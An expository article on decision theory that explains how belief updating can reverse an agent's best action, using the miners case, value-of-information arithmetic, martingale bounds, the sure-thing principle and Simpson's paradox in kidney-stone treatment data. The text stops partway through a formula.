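# Stability of an AI agent's learned ranking of actions when its beliefs are updated

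## What an agent's ranking of actions is and how learning changes it

In decision theory, an agent is anything that can weigh options and act on the result, usually a person but sometimes a company or a computer program. An agent's ranking of actions is the order in which it places the actions open to it, from best to worst, given its current beliefs and values. When the agent learns something, that order can change, and the top action can lose its place. Such a reversal is often sensible. For example, someone who planned a picnic should stay home after seeing a storm coming. In other cases, a reversal is a sign that the agent's attitudes do not fit together over time, or that the process by which it learns has spoiled a ranking that was sound before.

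### The parts of a decision

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) presents the best-known normative theory of choice under uncertainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). An action is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world might be, outside the agent's control and possibly unknown to it. An outcome is what an action leads to in a particular state. For example, if the possible states are rain and no rain, going for a stroll without an umbrella leads to a miserable, wet stroll in the first and a very comfortable one in the second. Taking the umbrella leads to a fairly comfortable stroll in both. In Savage's scheme, the agent values outcomes and has beliefs about states, and the worth of an action depends on both.

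A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. A belief, for these purposes, is a probability that the agent gives to a state. The expected utility of an action is the utility of its outcomes averaged by their probabilities:

EU(action) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the action in that state)

On the orthodox view, the agent should rank its actions by this number.

The formula depends on the distances between the utilities of outcomes, as well as on their order. An even chance of outcomes worth 2 and 4 averages 3, so it ranks above an even chance of outcomes worth 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. If the best outcome rises from 5 to 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and ranks above the first. Changing the zero point or the unit, by adding a constant to all the utilities or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't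 change how the agent ranks its actions.

Learning changes the ranking by changing the agent's probabilities. By default, an update means Bayesian conditioning. When the agent learns that A is true, it replaces its old probabilities P with Q(·) = P(·|A), the probabilities it already held on the supposition of A. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) illustrates this with a choice between two lottery tickets, one held in the seller's left hand and one in the right. At first the chooser has no reason to favour either. Then she learns the winning number and sees it on the left-hand ticket. Her probability that this ticket wins rises from 0.001 per cent to 99.999 per cent (short of certainty, because she might have misread it), and she now prefers it. Strohmaier and Messerli call this new preference derived, and call her unchanged preference for a winning ticket fundamental.

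### Ten miners

A case with three actions shows the separation better. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and their rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking a shaft sends all the water into the other and drowns anyone there. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner drowns. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) uses this case in an argument about the word "ought". Kolodny and MacFarlane took the case from Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan.

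Let p be the rescuers' probability that the miners are in shaft A, and let utility be the number of lives saved.

| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With p at one half, blocking either shaft saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking neither is therefore on top, although the rescuers know for certain that some other action would save everyone. Blocking A overtakes it when 10p exceeds 9, that is, when p passes 0.9. Blocking B overtakes it when p drops below 0.1. All the while the ranking of outcomes stays where it was: ten saved is better than nine, and nine is better than none. (The two blocking actions also swap places with each other as p crosses one half. A reversal, unless the context makes clear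 otherwise, means a change at the top.)

Suppose a rescuer listens at shaft A. She has a 0.8 chance of hearing what sounds like tapping if the miners are there, and a 0.1 chance if they are in B, because of creaking timber. She hears the sound, and conditioning raises p from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89. This is a large change in belief, but the best action stays the same, because blocking A now saves 8.9 miners on average and the alternative saves 9 for certain. She listens again and hears the same sound. If the two sounds are independent given where the miners are, p rises to about 0.985 and blocking A saves 9.85 on average. The second sound changed her belief much less than the first, but it reversed the ranking because it moved p past the threshold of 0.9. The size of a change in belief is therefore a poor guide to whether the action should change.

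The threshold depends on the stakes. If blocking neither shaft saved only six miners, blocking A would overtake it at a probability of 0.6, and one spell of tapping would have been enough. The order of the outcomes would still be all saved, some saved, none saved. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard on this point and add the example of a driver at a blind country junction. Whether the driver should speed through depends on whether the hazard is a collision or a mud puddle, even if the probabilities and the order of the outcomes are the same.

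### What can cause a reversal

The tapping is information about the world, which is the cause that decision theory handles best. Four others can produce the same visible effect.

An agent may learn something about its own choice. If the miners had tried to guess which shaft the rescuers would block and had gone there, a rescuer who noticed herself leaning towards A would have evidence that the miners were in A, and so a reason to lean further. Savage's theory excludes such cases, because his axioms are plausible only if the states are probabilistically independent of the actions. A smoker who treats her own life span as a state breaks this condition, since smoking affects it. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 drops the condition. It weights outcomes by their probability given the action, and it treats actions as propositions, with probabilities like any others. The Stanford Encyclopedia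 of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* records the philosopher Isaac Levi's objection that an agent's probabilities for its own acts have no sensible interpretation.

Conditioning can only redistribute probability among possibilities the agent already has in view, so noticing a new possibility is a different kind of change. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a variant in which an adviser knows more hydrology than the rescuers. If both shafts stay open, the first rush of water will bring down a clay wall that seals off A and floods B. If the rescuers block A, the sandbags will eventually give way, half the water will go into each shaft, and one miner will drown. Blocking A is now the safe action that saves nine, and blocking neither is a gamble. Rescuers who had never thought of the wall would have assigned no probability to its collapse, so they would have none to update.

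The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, Reverse Bayesianism, under which the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same when an agent becomes aware of new ones. Shafts A and B would stay equally likely. The rule does not determine the probability of the new story about the wall, and the ranking here depends on that probability. With p at one half, blocking A ranks first only if the story has a probability above one half. Critics of the rule include Katie Steele, H. Orri Stefánsson and Anna Mahtani.

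An agent's ranking of actions can also change because its values change. Before he sails, Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens without being restrained and then go home to Ithaca, but he predicts that the song will make him want to stay on the island for good. The song changes which outcome he prefers, even if it teaches him nothing about Ithaca or the island. Time preference can have a similar effect. A person may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30, and a month later prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* warns that some preference structures can prompt a series of decisions that serve a person's ongoing concerns very badly.

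The distinction between learning a fact and changing one's values depends partly on how outcomes are described. Suppose someone chooses cocoa for the weekend, hears that it will be hot, and switches to lemonade. Her tastes seem to have changed if the outcomes are simply "I drink cocoa" and "I drink lemonade", but not if they include the weather, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather". Savage's theory requires the finer description, because an outcome has to include everything that matters to its value. But the theory also requires a ranking of every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible combinations such as drinking lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. And an observer who may always redescribe the outcomes can explain away any reversal, so an agent can be shown to be incoherent only if there is some limit on redescription.

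Finally, the agent may learn badly. Suppose the rescuer hears tapping once, a colleague reports the same sound back to her, and she counts the report as a second piece of evidence. She arrives at a probability of 0.985 when her evidence supports only 0.89, and she blocks A, so her ranking has reversed when it should not have. Trained networks can make a related mistake called churn, in which training on some situations changes the network's outputs for others.

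The discussion below is mainly about information on the world and on the agent's own choice, and about errors in learning. The agent's values stay fixed except in cases that depend on their changing, and new possibilities are discussed where an agent could mistake them for ordinary evidence.

### Two senses of "learned"

A machine's "learned" ranking can take two forms. A program may hold explicit probabilities, update them on evidence and recompute its expected utilities, much as the rescuer did. Or the ranking may be encoded in the parameters of a trained neural network. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by reward, often produces a network that takes a description of the situation as input and returns an estimate of the reward to come for each action. The program then takes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. No part of this calculation has to correspond to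 a probability for shaft A.

This makes it easy to confuse two different events. The network's greedy action may differ between a flood with tapping and one without, even though its parameters are the same. That difference is a response to information, and we can compare it with the rescuer's response by checking whether the network switches actions at about the point where p passes 0.9. Further training, however, changes the parameters, so the greedy action for the same flood can change without any new evidence about that flood. The change may correct a bad estimate or be an accident of training, and the reversal alone is not enough to tell which.

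Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function, paired with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit, represents the agent as maximising expected utility. That probability function can be read as the agent's beliefs, but we can't use his proof to infer the network's beliefs from its choices, because the proof requires a ranking of all assignments of outcomes to states and a network with three outputs ranks only three actions at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement that explains choice, while many economists identify it with the pattern of choice itself. A stored ranking fits the economists' reading. Whether the network has preferences on the philosophers' reading is an open question, but expected utility can still serve as a standard for its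 choices.

### Plans and consistency over time

So far the rescuer has reacted to each sound as it came, but she could also have decided beforehand how to respond. A plan is a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns an action to each thing the agent might learn. In reinforcement learning it is usually called a policy. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* represents the problem as a tree that branches at some points because the agent makes a choice and at others because it learns something. A plan selects one branch at each point where the agent chooses.

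A rescuer who will listen twice may hear tapping twice, once or not at all. With three possible actions for each result, she has 27 plans to choose from. The best plan is to block A if she hears tapping twice, block B if she hears none (which lowers p to about 0.05), and block neither if she hears it once. This plan saves 9.5 miners on average. If she follows it and hears tapping twice, her ranking of actions reverses, from favouring "block neither" before she listened to favouring "block A", without any change to her plan.

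An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best in advance is still the one it judges best at each later point the plan reaches. Bradley and Stefánsson instead define dynamic consistency by conduct: the agent is consistent if, at each point of choice, it carries out the plan it chose at the start. An agent that follows its plan even though it no longer thinks the plan best is consistent only by their definition.

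Forward-looking choice means choosing only by what can still happen. After two spells of tapping, the rescuer gives no weight to what she would have done after two silences. Decision theorists call this consequentialism, but it is different from the moral theory of that name. For the rescuer the two requirements agree, because when she looks ahead after the tapping, she chooses the action she had planned.

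They need not always agree. Bradley and Stefánsson adapt an example from the economist Peter Diamond, in which someone has one indivisible good to give to either of two equally deserving people. She thinks tossing a coin is fairer than simply picking one of them, so she plans to toss it and give the good to the winner. If she considers only what lies ahead once the coin has landed, she again has one good and two equally deserving people, and her reason for tossing the coin is a reason to toss it again.

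## When new information should change the best action

New information can improve a decision only if it might change what the agent does. If the rescuer at the mine will leave both shafts open whatever she hears, listening won't save any more miners, even if it greatly changes her beliefs.

### What a signal is worth

The value of information is the difference between what the agent can expect if she learns before choosing and what she can expect if she chooses now:

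Value of information = Σ P(e) × max EU(action given e) − max EU(action)

The sum runs over the results e that the observation might have, and "max" means the value of the best available action.

Suppose again that the ten miners are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B, so blocking neither is best and saves nine. The rescuers have a listening device that indicates one shaft and is right 80 per cent of the time, wherever the miners are. If it indicates A, p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and blocking A would save eight on average. The same is true of B. Blocking neither still saves nine, so the device doesn't help. If the device were right 95 per cent of the time, blocking the indicated shaft would save 9.5 on average, which is 0.5 more than blocking neither. Even a perfect device would save only one more miner, since blocking neither already guarantees nine.

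If the rescuers have two of the 80 per cent devices, with independent errors, the devices agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. When they agree, the indicated shaft is the right one with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.941, and blocking it saves 9.41 on average. When they disagree, p is back at 0.5 and the rescuers save nine by blocking neither. The overall average is 9.28, so the two devices together are worth 0.28 lives, although either alone is worth nothing. A rescuer who evaluated each device as if it were her last observation would reject both, because the value of an observation depends on what the agent can learn afterwards.

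Getting information often has a downside, and delay is a common one. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) describes a firm that must bet on one of two technologies. The right one pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, but if the firm waits, its payoff is multiplied by a factor δ below 1. At even odds, betting now is worth 4 and waiting to find out which technology is right is worth 5δ, so waiting can be justified only if δ is at least 0.8. Below that, no prior belief or stream of information could justify waiting, because a firm that chooses immediately by coin toss gets 4 on average, whichever technology is right.

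### Good's proof that free information never hurts in expectation

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence if a probability based on less is also correct for its own evidence. In his example, a horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that fact and much more about the race. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967, which Torsell (2024) reconstructs in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

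Good's proof relies on the fact that an action's expected utility now is the average of the expected utilities it might have after the observation:

EU(action) = Σ P(e) × EU(action given e)

An agent who acts before seeing a result e must choose one action for all possible results, so the most she can expect is max Σ P(e) × EU(action given e). If she sees the result first, she can choose the best action for each one and expect Σ P(e) × max EU(action given e). The best action for a given result is at least as good for that result as the action she would have chosen without seeing it, so each term in the second sum, and therefore the total, is at least as large as in the first. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes the proof as comparing the maximum of an average with the average of the maxima.

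The two sums are equal only if one action is best, or tied for best, after every possible result. With one 80 per cent device, blocking neither shaft is such an action.

Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved a similar result before Good, in a note first published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Savage gave his own proof in 1954. Good also extended the conclusion to evidence the agent already has. Consulting records is itself an observation, so an agent gains nothing by leaving them unread if reading them takes almost no time or effort.

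The proof needs several assumptions, some of which are easy to miss:

- The observation is free, in time and effort as well as money.
- The agent has a single probability function and a fixed utility function, and the same actions will be available afterwards.
- She will condition on what she learns and then choose an action with the highest expected utility, and she is certain of this in advance.
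- The possible results exclude one another and cover everything she might learn.
- Knowing the result does not alter what an action is worth in a given state. Schwarz's counterexample is a reader who would enjoy a crime novel until someone tells him who the villain is.
- Making the observation has no effect on the states and is not itself evidence about them. In another of Schwarz's cases, a predictor has put money into one of two boxes according to whether she expected the chooser to look out of the window.

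The assumption about conditioning can be loosened. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) proves the same result for an agent whose evidence is uncertain and who updates by Richard Jeffrey's rule. The assumption of a single probability function is harder to give up, since *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise probabilities. An agent who updates badly also has no guarantee. If the rescuer counts one report from an 80 per cent device twice, her probability that the report is right rises to 0.941 and she blocks the indicated shaft. She then saves eight miners on average, one fewer than if she had ignored the report.

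Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only what the agent can expect before it receives the information. One time in twenty, the 95 per cent device points to the wrong shaft, the rescuers block it, and all ten miners drown. Nine would have lived if the rescuers had ignored the device. Using it was still the right decision, because it saves one more miner in each of the other nineteen cases.

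### How often a coherent agent can reverse

The averaging step in Good's proof also applies to beliefs. Before an observation, the average of the probabilities the agent might end up with is

Σ P(e) × P(A given e) = Σ P(A and e) = P(A),

which is the probability she has already. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. With the 95 per cent device, p will go to 0.95 or 0.05 with equal chances, and these average 0.5. The rescuer knows that her belief will move by 0.45, but not in which direction. If she expected it to rise on average, she would already have reason to raise it.

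This limits how often new evidence can reverse her ranking. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and can listen for as long as she likes, with any equipment. Blocking A becomes as good as blocking neither when p reaches 0.9. To bound the chance that this ever happens, suppose she stops listening as soon as it does. Her final belief must still average 0.5. If she reaches 0.9 with probability q, those cases contribute at least 0.9q to the average, and the remaining cases contribute at least zero. So 0.9q is at most 0.5, and q is at most 5/9.

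The rescuer can also bound the chance of being badly misled. At the outset, the probability that p will ever reach 0.9 is at most 5/9. If it does, the probability that the miners are in B is at most 0.1. The probability that p will reach 0.9 and the miners are in B is therefore at most 0.1 × 5/9, or 1/18. Since the miners are in B with probability 1/2, the probability that p will ever reach 0.9 given that they are in B is at most 1/9.

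Going back and forth is rarer still. Once p has reached 0.9, the probability of B is at most 0.1, and by the same reasoning it has at most a one-in-five chance of ever returning to 0.5. From there, the chance that p climbs to 0.9 again is at most 5/9. Each further climb therefore multiplies the bound by 1/9, so the probability of two climbs is at most 5/81, or about 6 per cent, and the probability of three is below 0.7 per cent. Leike and Hutter (2014), in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, prove more generally that the probability of changing one's belief in a hypothesis many times by at least a fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of changes.

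Joseph Doob's upcrossing inequality bounds the expected number of climbs. *Lecture 5*, a set of university notes on martingales, introduces it through a gambling strategy. Treat p as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the miners are in A. A gambler buys a ticket when the price is at or below 0.5, sells it when the price reaches 0.9, and repeats. He gains at least 0.4 on each completed climb. But because the price is a martingale, no strategy that relies only on past prices can make money on average, so his expected gains can't exceed his expected loss on a ticket he still holds at the end. That loss is at most 0.5, the most he could have paid for the ticket. The expected number of climbs is therefore at most 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, however long the learning lasts.

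This bound is looser than necessary for a belief that starts at 0.5. The price always averages 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1, so the average amount by which it ends up below 0.5 is at most 0.25. That lowers the bound to 0.625, which is also the sum of the bounds on one climb, two climbs, three climbs and so on.

An observer who sees only actions can still put a limit on how often new information could justify a reversal. De Oliveira and Lamba describe a chief executive who may invest in two rounds at a cost of 1 each. If both rounds go ahead, the project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. If she invests once and then pulls back, she loses 1 whatever the conditions, and would have done better by never starting. Her choices were still rational if she had good news before the first round and bad news before the second. But suppose a fraction q of such executives pull back.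 They lose 1 each, and the others gain at most 2 each, so starting is worthwhile on average only if 2(1 − q) is at least q, which means q can be at most two-thirds. If more than two-thirds of a large sample pulled back, nothing they had learned could justify their choices, at least if the payoffs were as described.

### Testing for too much or too little change of mind

A similar test for beliefs does not require the observer to know what evidence the agent had. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) show that a Bayesian's expected belief movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the belief over time. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the agent assigns, so it is 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

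The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief goes from p to p′ in one step, then

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The agent knows 2p − 1 before the step, and p − p′ averages zero because beliefs are a martingale. So the product (2p − 1)(p − p′) averages zero, and so does its total over any number of steps.

The two 80 per cent devices illustrate the result. If they disagree, p goes from 0.5 to 0.8 (or 0.2) and back, a movement of 0.18, and the rescuer is no more certain than when she began. If they agree, the movement is only about 0.11, but uncertainty falls by about 0.19. Weighted by the probabilities of the two cases, the average movement and the average fall in uncertainty are both about 0.13. A coherent agent may sometimes change her mind for no net gain in certainty, but other cases, in which her uncertainty falls by more than the movement, have to balance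 these.

If the truth eventually comes out, uncertainty ends at zero, so expected movement equals the initial uncertainty, which is 0.25 for a belief that starts at 0.5. A single history can then be suspicious by itself. Movement above 5 has at most a 5 per cent probability, because a higher probability would push the average over 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper lowers this cutoff to 2.69 with a further argument about variance. A belief that jumped from 0.5 to 0.9 and then crossed four times between 0.9 and 0.1 would have a movement of 2.72, which is above the lower cutoff.

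Too little movement is harder to detect than too much. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and he has an even chance of getting through a long campaign without one. If he makes none, an observer's belief that he will win rises slightly each day until it reaches certainty. Total movement, the sum of the squared daily changes, is then close to zero, although the observer has made no mistake. The paper therefore relies mainly on averages over many histories. For 200 independent histories that start at 0.5 and end in certainty, total movement should average 50 and lie between 14.6 and 85.4 with 95 per cent probability.

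When people overreact to new evidence, or neglect what they knew before it arrived (base-rate neglect), their beliefs tend to move more than their uncertainty falls. When they underreact, or give their existing opinion too much weight, their beliefs tend to move less. In a simulation with twenty signals, each right 75 per cent of the time, even modest base-rate neglect produced almost two and a half times as much movement as the reduction in uncertainty warranted. Comparable overreaction produced only about a quarter more than warranted.

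Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly three hundred geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than their reduction in uncertainty warranted, and those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports-betting market moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. The estimates of an algorithm that predicts the winner during baseball games moved slightly too little.

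Random errors in recording a belief look like extra changes of mind, so they bias the test towards finding overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large to account for the forecasters' 20 per cent excess. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this bias directly and still finds overreaction in the language models studied.

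A person can also pass the test and be far from ideal. The term 2p − 1 is zero at one half, so the test can't detect any error in the first step from 0.5, where the rescuer mistakes one report for two. Someone who overlooks a piece of evidence also passes, because her beliefs match those of a Bayesian who never received it. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out too. This may matter in practice, since *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) finds that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone near a threshold who makes too much of weak evidence will reverse her ranking when the evidence doesn't support it, while making too little of strong evidence leaves an action ranked first after another should have replaced it.

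### Where the limits do not apply

All these limits are calculated from the agent's own probabilities, so she can rely on them in practice only if her model of the evidence is right. Augenblick and Rabin describe a long race in which two candidates take turns being at risk of a gaffe, and the first to make one loses. An observer who puts the risk at one in four per turn gives the candidate at risk a 3/7 chance of winning, which rises to 4/7 if he gets through his turn. Under her model, she should expect fewer than two such rises for either candidate before the race ends. But if both candidates are too careful ever to make a gaffe, her belief will move between 3/7 and 4/7 for as long as the race lasts, and she will keep switching which candidate she would back at even odds, even though she conditions correctly every time.

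Sometimes the agent has no model of how the new information was produced. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, give the example of a doctor who learns from an AI-assisted assessment that 80 per cent of similar patients improved. If she had no prior view of what the software might report, or of how its reports depend on the patient's condition, she can't apply Bayes' rule. They propose that she adopt the belief closest to her old one that fits the report. But there is more than one reasonable measure of closeness, and for some kinds of report two people with the same prior can end up with different beliefs. Treating every possible report as an ordinary signal with some probability doesn't help either, because Dominiak and colleagues prove that almost any way of updating can then pass as Bayesian.

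An agent that does not condition on all its evidence can keep reversing its choice indefinitely. If a rescuer hears an endless series of independent reports from the 95 per cent device but remembers only the latest, she will change her mind after about one report in ten, for ever, while a Bayesian would soon be almost certain. Yet the shaft she considers 95 per cent likely is the right one 95 per cent of the time, so only comparing her stated probabilities with the facts would not reveal the problem, but measuring how much her beliefs move would.

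Finally, the limits apply to changes of a fixed size, and near a tie a ranking can reverse after a very small change. If the risk of a gaffe in the two-candidate race is one in a thousand per turn, a perfect Bayesian's belief has a better than 90 per cent chance of alternating between 999/1999 and 1000/1999 for a hundred turns. If she were betting at even odds, she would switch candidates every turn, though the total movement of her belief would be only about 0.000025. Leike and Hutter construct martingales that oscillate indefinitely, with ever smaller swings. Such reversals matter little if the agent can switch freely. For example, when the rescuer's p is 0.901, blocking A saves only a hundredth of a life more in expectation than blocking neither.

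## Reversals that can be foreseen before the information arrives

Suppose the rescuer at the mine has one listening device that is right 80 per cent of the time, and a habit of counting each report twice. Before she switches the device on, she correctly works out that its report won't justify blocking a shaft, so she plans to leave both open. But whichever shaft it indicates, she will become 94 per cent sure the miners are there and want to block it. She can foresee this reversal before she hears the report, because "block the indicated shaft" will overtake "block neither" in her ranking whatever the device reports.

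Her position is hard to defend. If she has good reasons now for leaving the shafts open, no report from this device should override them. If every possible report would justify blocking the indicated shaft, she doesn't need to wait for a report before adopting that plan.

Some predictable changes at the top of a ranking are harmless. With a device that is right 95 per cent of the time, a rescuer who counts correctly also knows that "block neither" will lose first place whatever she hears. But she already prefers the plan of blocking whichever shaft the device indicates, and she carries it out. A predictable change is a problem only when the same two options change places whatever the agent learns.

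### The sure-thing principle

Such an agent violates a principle that Savage illustrated with a story about a businessman, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl retells in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016). The businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. He concludes that he should buy now, although he doesn't know who will win. In general, an agent who would prefer f to g on learning that B is true, and also on learning that B is false, should prefer f to g before she knows which is the case.

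The principle follows from the averaging step in Good's proof, with B and not B as the two possible results:

EU(f) = P(B) × EU(f given B) + P(not B) × EU(f given not B)

The same formula holds for g, with the same weights, so if f has the higher expected utility in both cases, it also has the higher expected utility overall. The argument fails for the rescuer who counts reports twice only because the probabilities she ends up with are not the ones she used when she planned.

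The cases must be mutually exclusive. Pearl cites a proof by the game theorist Robert Aumann and colleagues that the principle can fail if they overlap. For example, a bet on which of three equally likely cards is on top of a pack pays 3 dollars if it is card 2 and loses 2 dollars if it is card 1 or card 3. Someone who learned that it was not card 1 would expect to gain 50 cents, as would someone who learned that it was not card 3. At least one of these facts is always true, but the bet still loses a third of a dollar on average, because card 2 is counted in both cases.

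Savage did not use the businessman's reasoning as an axiom because it relies on "knowing", which his theory had not defined. His formal axiom, P2, applies when two actions have the same outcomes if some event E does not occur. It requires the agent's preference between them to stay the same if those shared outcomes are replaced with any other shared outcomes. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that the businessman compares only two actions, whereas the axiom compares two pairs of actions, so the story is a better illustration of dominance than of P2. The axiom is about a single moment and involves no learning, but an agent who violates it will have trouble when information arrives, as the urn example below shows.

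### Why a consistent agent conditions

The sure-thing principle restricts how an agent's preferences fit together, while dynamic consistency restricts how her preferences before a signal fit with those after it. For an agent who maximises expected utility, dynamic consistency is equivalent to Bayesian updating. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) prove a version of this result and credit the economist Paolo Ghirardato with the earliest formal treatment, in 2002.

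Suppose an agent ranks plans before a signal arrives and actions after each signal s, maximising expected utility with the same utilities both times. Take any two plans that differ only in what they prescribe after s, where one prescribes f and the other g. She is dynamically consistent if, whenever she prefers the plan with f beforehand, she also prefers f to g after s. She provably meets this condition exactly when her probabilities after each signal come from Bayes' rule, using her own view of how likely each signal is in each state.

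The proof starts from the difference between the two plans:

EU(plan with f) − EU(plan with g) = P(s) × [EU(f given s) − EU(g given s)]

Everything the plans have in common cancels out, so her earlier ranking of the two plans matches the ranking of f and g by her probabilities conditional on s. By dynamic consistency, she ranks f and g the same way once s has arrived. Two probability functions that rank all possible actions alike under the same utilities must be identical, so her new probabilities are P(·|s). Her preferences therefore determine how likely she thinks s is in each state, which is P(state and s)/P(state).

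That view may be wrong. A rescuer whose device is right 80 per cent of the time, but who believes it is right 94 per cent of the time, would plan to block the indicated shaft and then do so. She would be dynamically consistent, even though her plan does worse than leaving both shafts open. The rescuer who counts reports twice is inconsistent because she plans with one accuracy and acts on another. An observer can tell the two rescuers apart by comparing their plans with their later choices, without knowing how accurate the device is.

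Noor and Yang are mainly interested in agents who distrust what they are told about a source. Such an agent gives some weight to the source's stated accuracy and the rest to another account of where the signal came from. If the rescuer gives equal weight to the device being right 80 per cent of the time and to it being no better than chance, she updates as though it were right 65 per cent of the time. She appears to underreact, but she is following Bayes' rule while doubting the device. Their everyday example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so improbable that the recipient suspects a scam.

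An inconsistent agent may also fail to reverse her ranking when she should. *Conservative Updating* (2021) models people who stick with the option they favoured earlier, even after receiving evidence on which they had planned to switch. Suppose a rescuer with the 95 per cent device plans to block the indicated shaft, but on hearing the report she raises her probability only to 0.8 and so leaves both shafts open. "Block neither" stays at the top of her ranking of actions when the report should have displaced it.

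The theorem assumes both dynamic consistency and forward-looking choice, which *Conservative Updating* states as separate conditions. It also does not restrict what the agent believes after an event to which she gave probability zero, because the two plans in the formula above are equally good when P(s) = 0, whatever f and g are. *Inertial Updating* (2023) calls this lack of restriction a major drawback of the standard model.

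The effort of evaluating an option can also break the link. In an example from *Complexity Aversion* (Gu and Chan, 2024), an investment pays 1, 3 or 4 in three equally likely states of the economy, and a simple alternative always pays 2. The investor chooses the alternative because the investment is too much trouble to think through. Then a report reveals that the economy is in the middle state, which makes the investment simple to evaluate, and she switches to it. If the investment's lowest payment were 2.5 and she still avoided it at first, she would switch whichever state she learned, so the reversal would be foreseeable even though she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

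### A reversal in hospital records

An agent that learns from records can seem to violate the sure-thing principle without making an arithmetic error. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig et al., 1986) reports results for 350 patients who had open surgery for kidney stones and 350 who had keyhole surgery (percutaneous nephrolithotomy), in which the surgeon removes the stones through a small puncture in the back. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) gives the success rates by stone size.

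| Patients | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Stones under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Larger or multiple stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

An agent that ranks the treatments by their overall success rates will put keyhole surgery first. If it then learns whether the patient's stones are small or large, it will switch to open surgery in either case. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

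The doctors knew how large the stones were and tended to give the less invasive treatment to less serious cases. About 77 per cent of the keyhole patients had small stones, compared with 25 per cent of the open-surgery patients. The overall rates therefore weight the two subgroups differently, and the easier cases raise keyhole surgery's rate. Stone size is a confounder, a variable that affects both which action someone takes and how well it turns out.

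The choice of surgery does not change the size of a patient's stones, so an agent deciding for a new patient should give each stone size the same weight for both treatments. Of the 700 patients, 51 per cent had small stones. With stone sizes weighted accordingly, the success rate is 83.3 per cent for open surgery and 77.9 per cent for keyhole surgery. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same correction and also ranks open surgery first. The agent now prefers open surgery both before and after it learns the stone size, so the reversal disappears.

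### When the action affects the event

The derivation of the sure-thing principle assumes that B has the same probability whichever action the agent takes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed Savage's story to show what can happen when this assumption fails. The election is now for mayor, and the businessman thinks that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman expects a Democratic mayor to be a disaster for the city. Suppose that buying is worth 1 to him whoever wins, that a Democratic victory would be a loss of 10, and that buying before the election would raise the probability of that victory from 0.4 to 0.6. He would be right to buy after the election, whatever the result, but buying beforehand would gain him 1 and increase his expected loss by 2, so he should wait.

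Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only where the states are independent of the actions. Pearl considers this far too restrictive, because it would exclude every case in which the people who choose a treatment differ from those who don't. He excludes only cases where the action causes a change in the probability of B. In his notation, the principle holds if

P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)),

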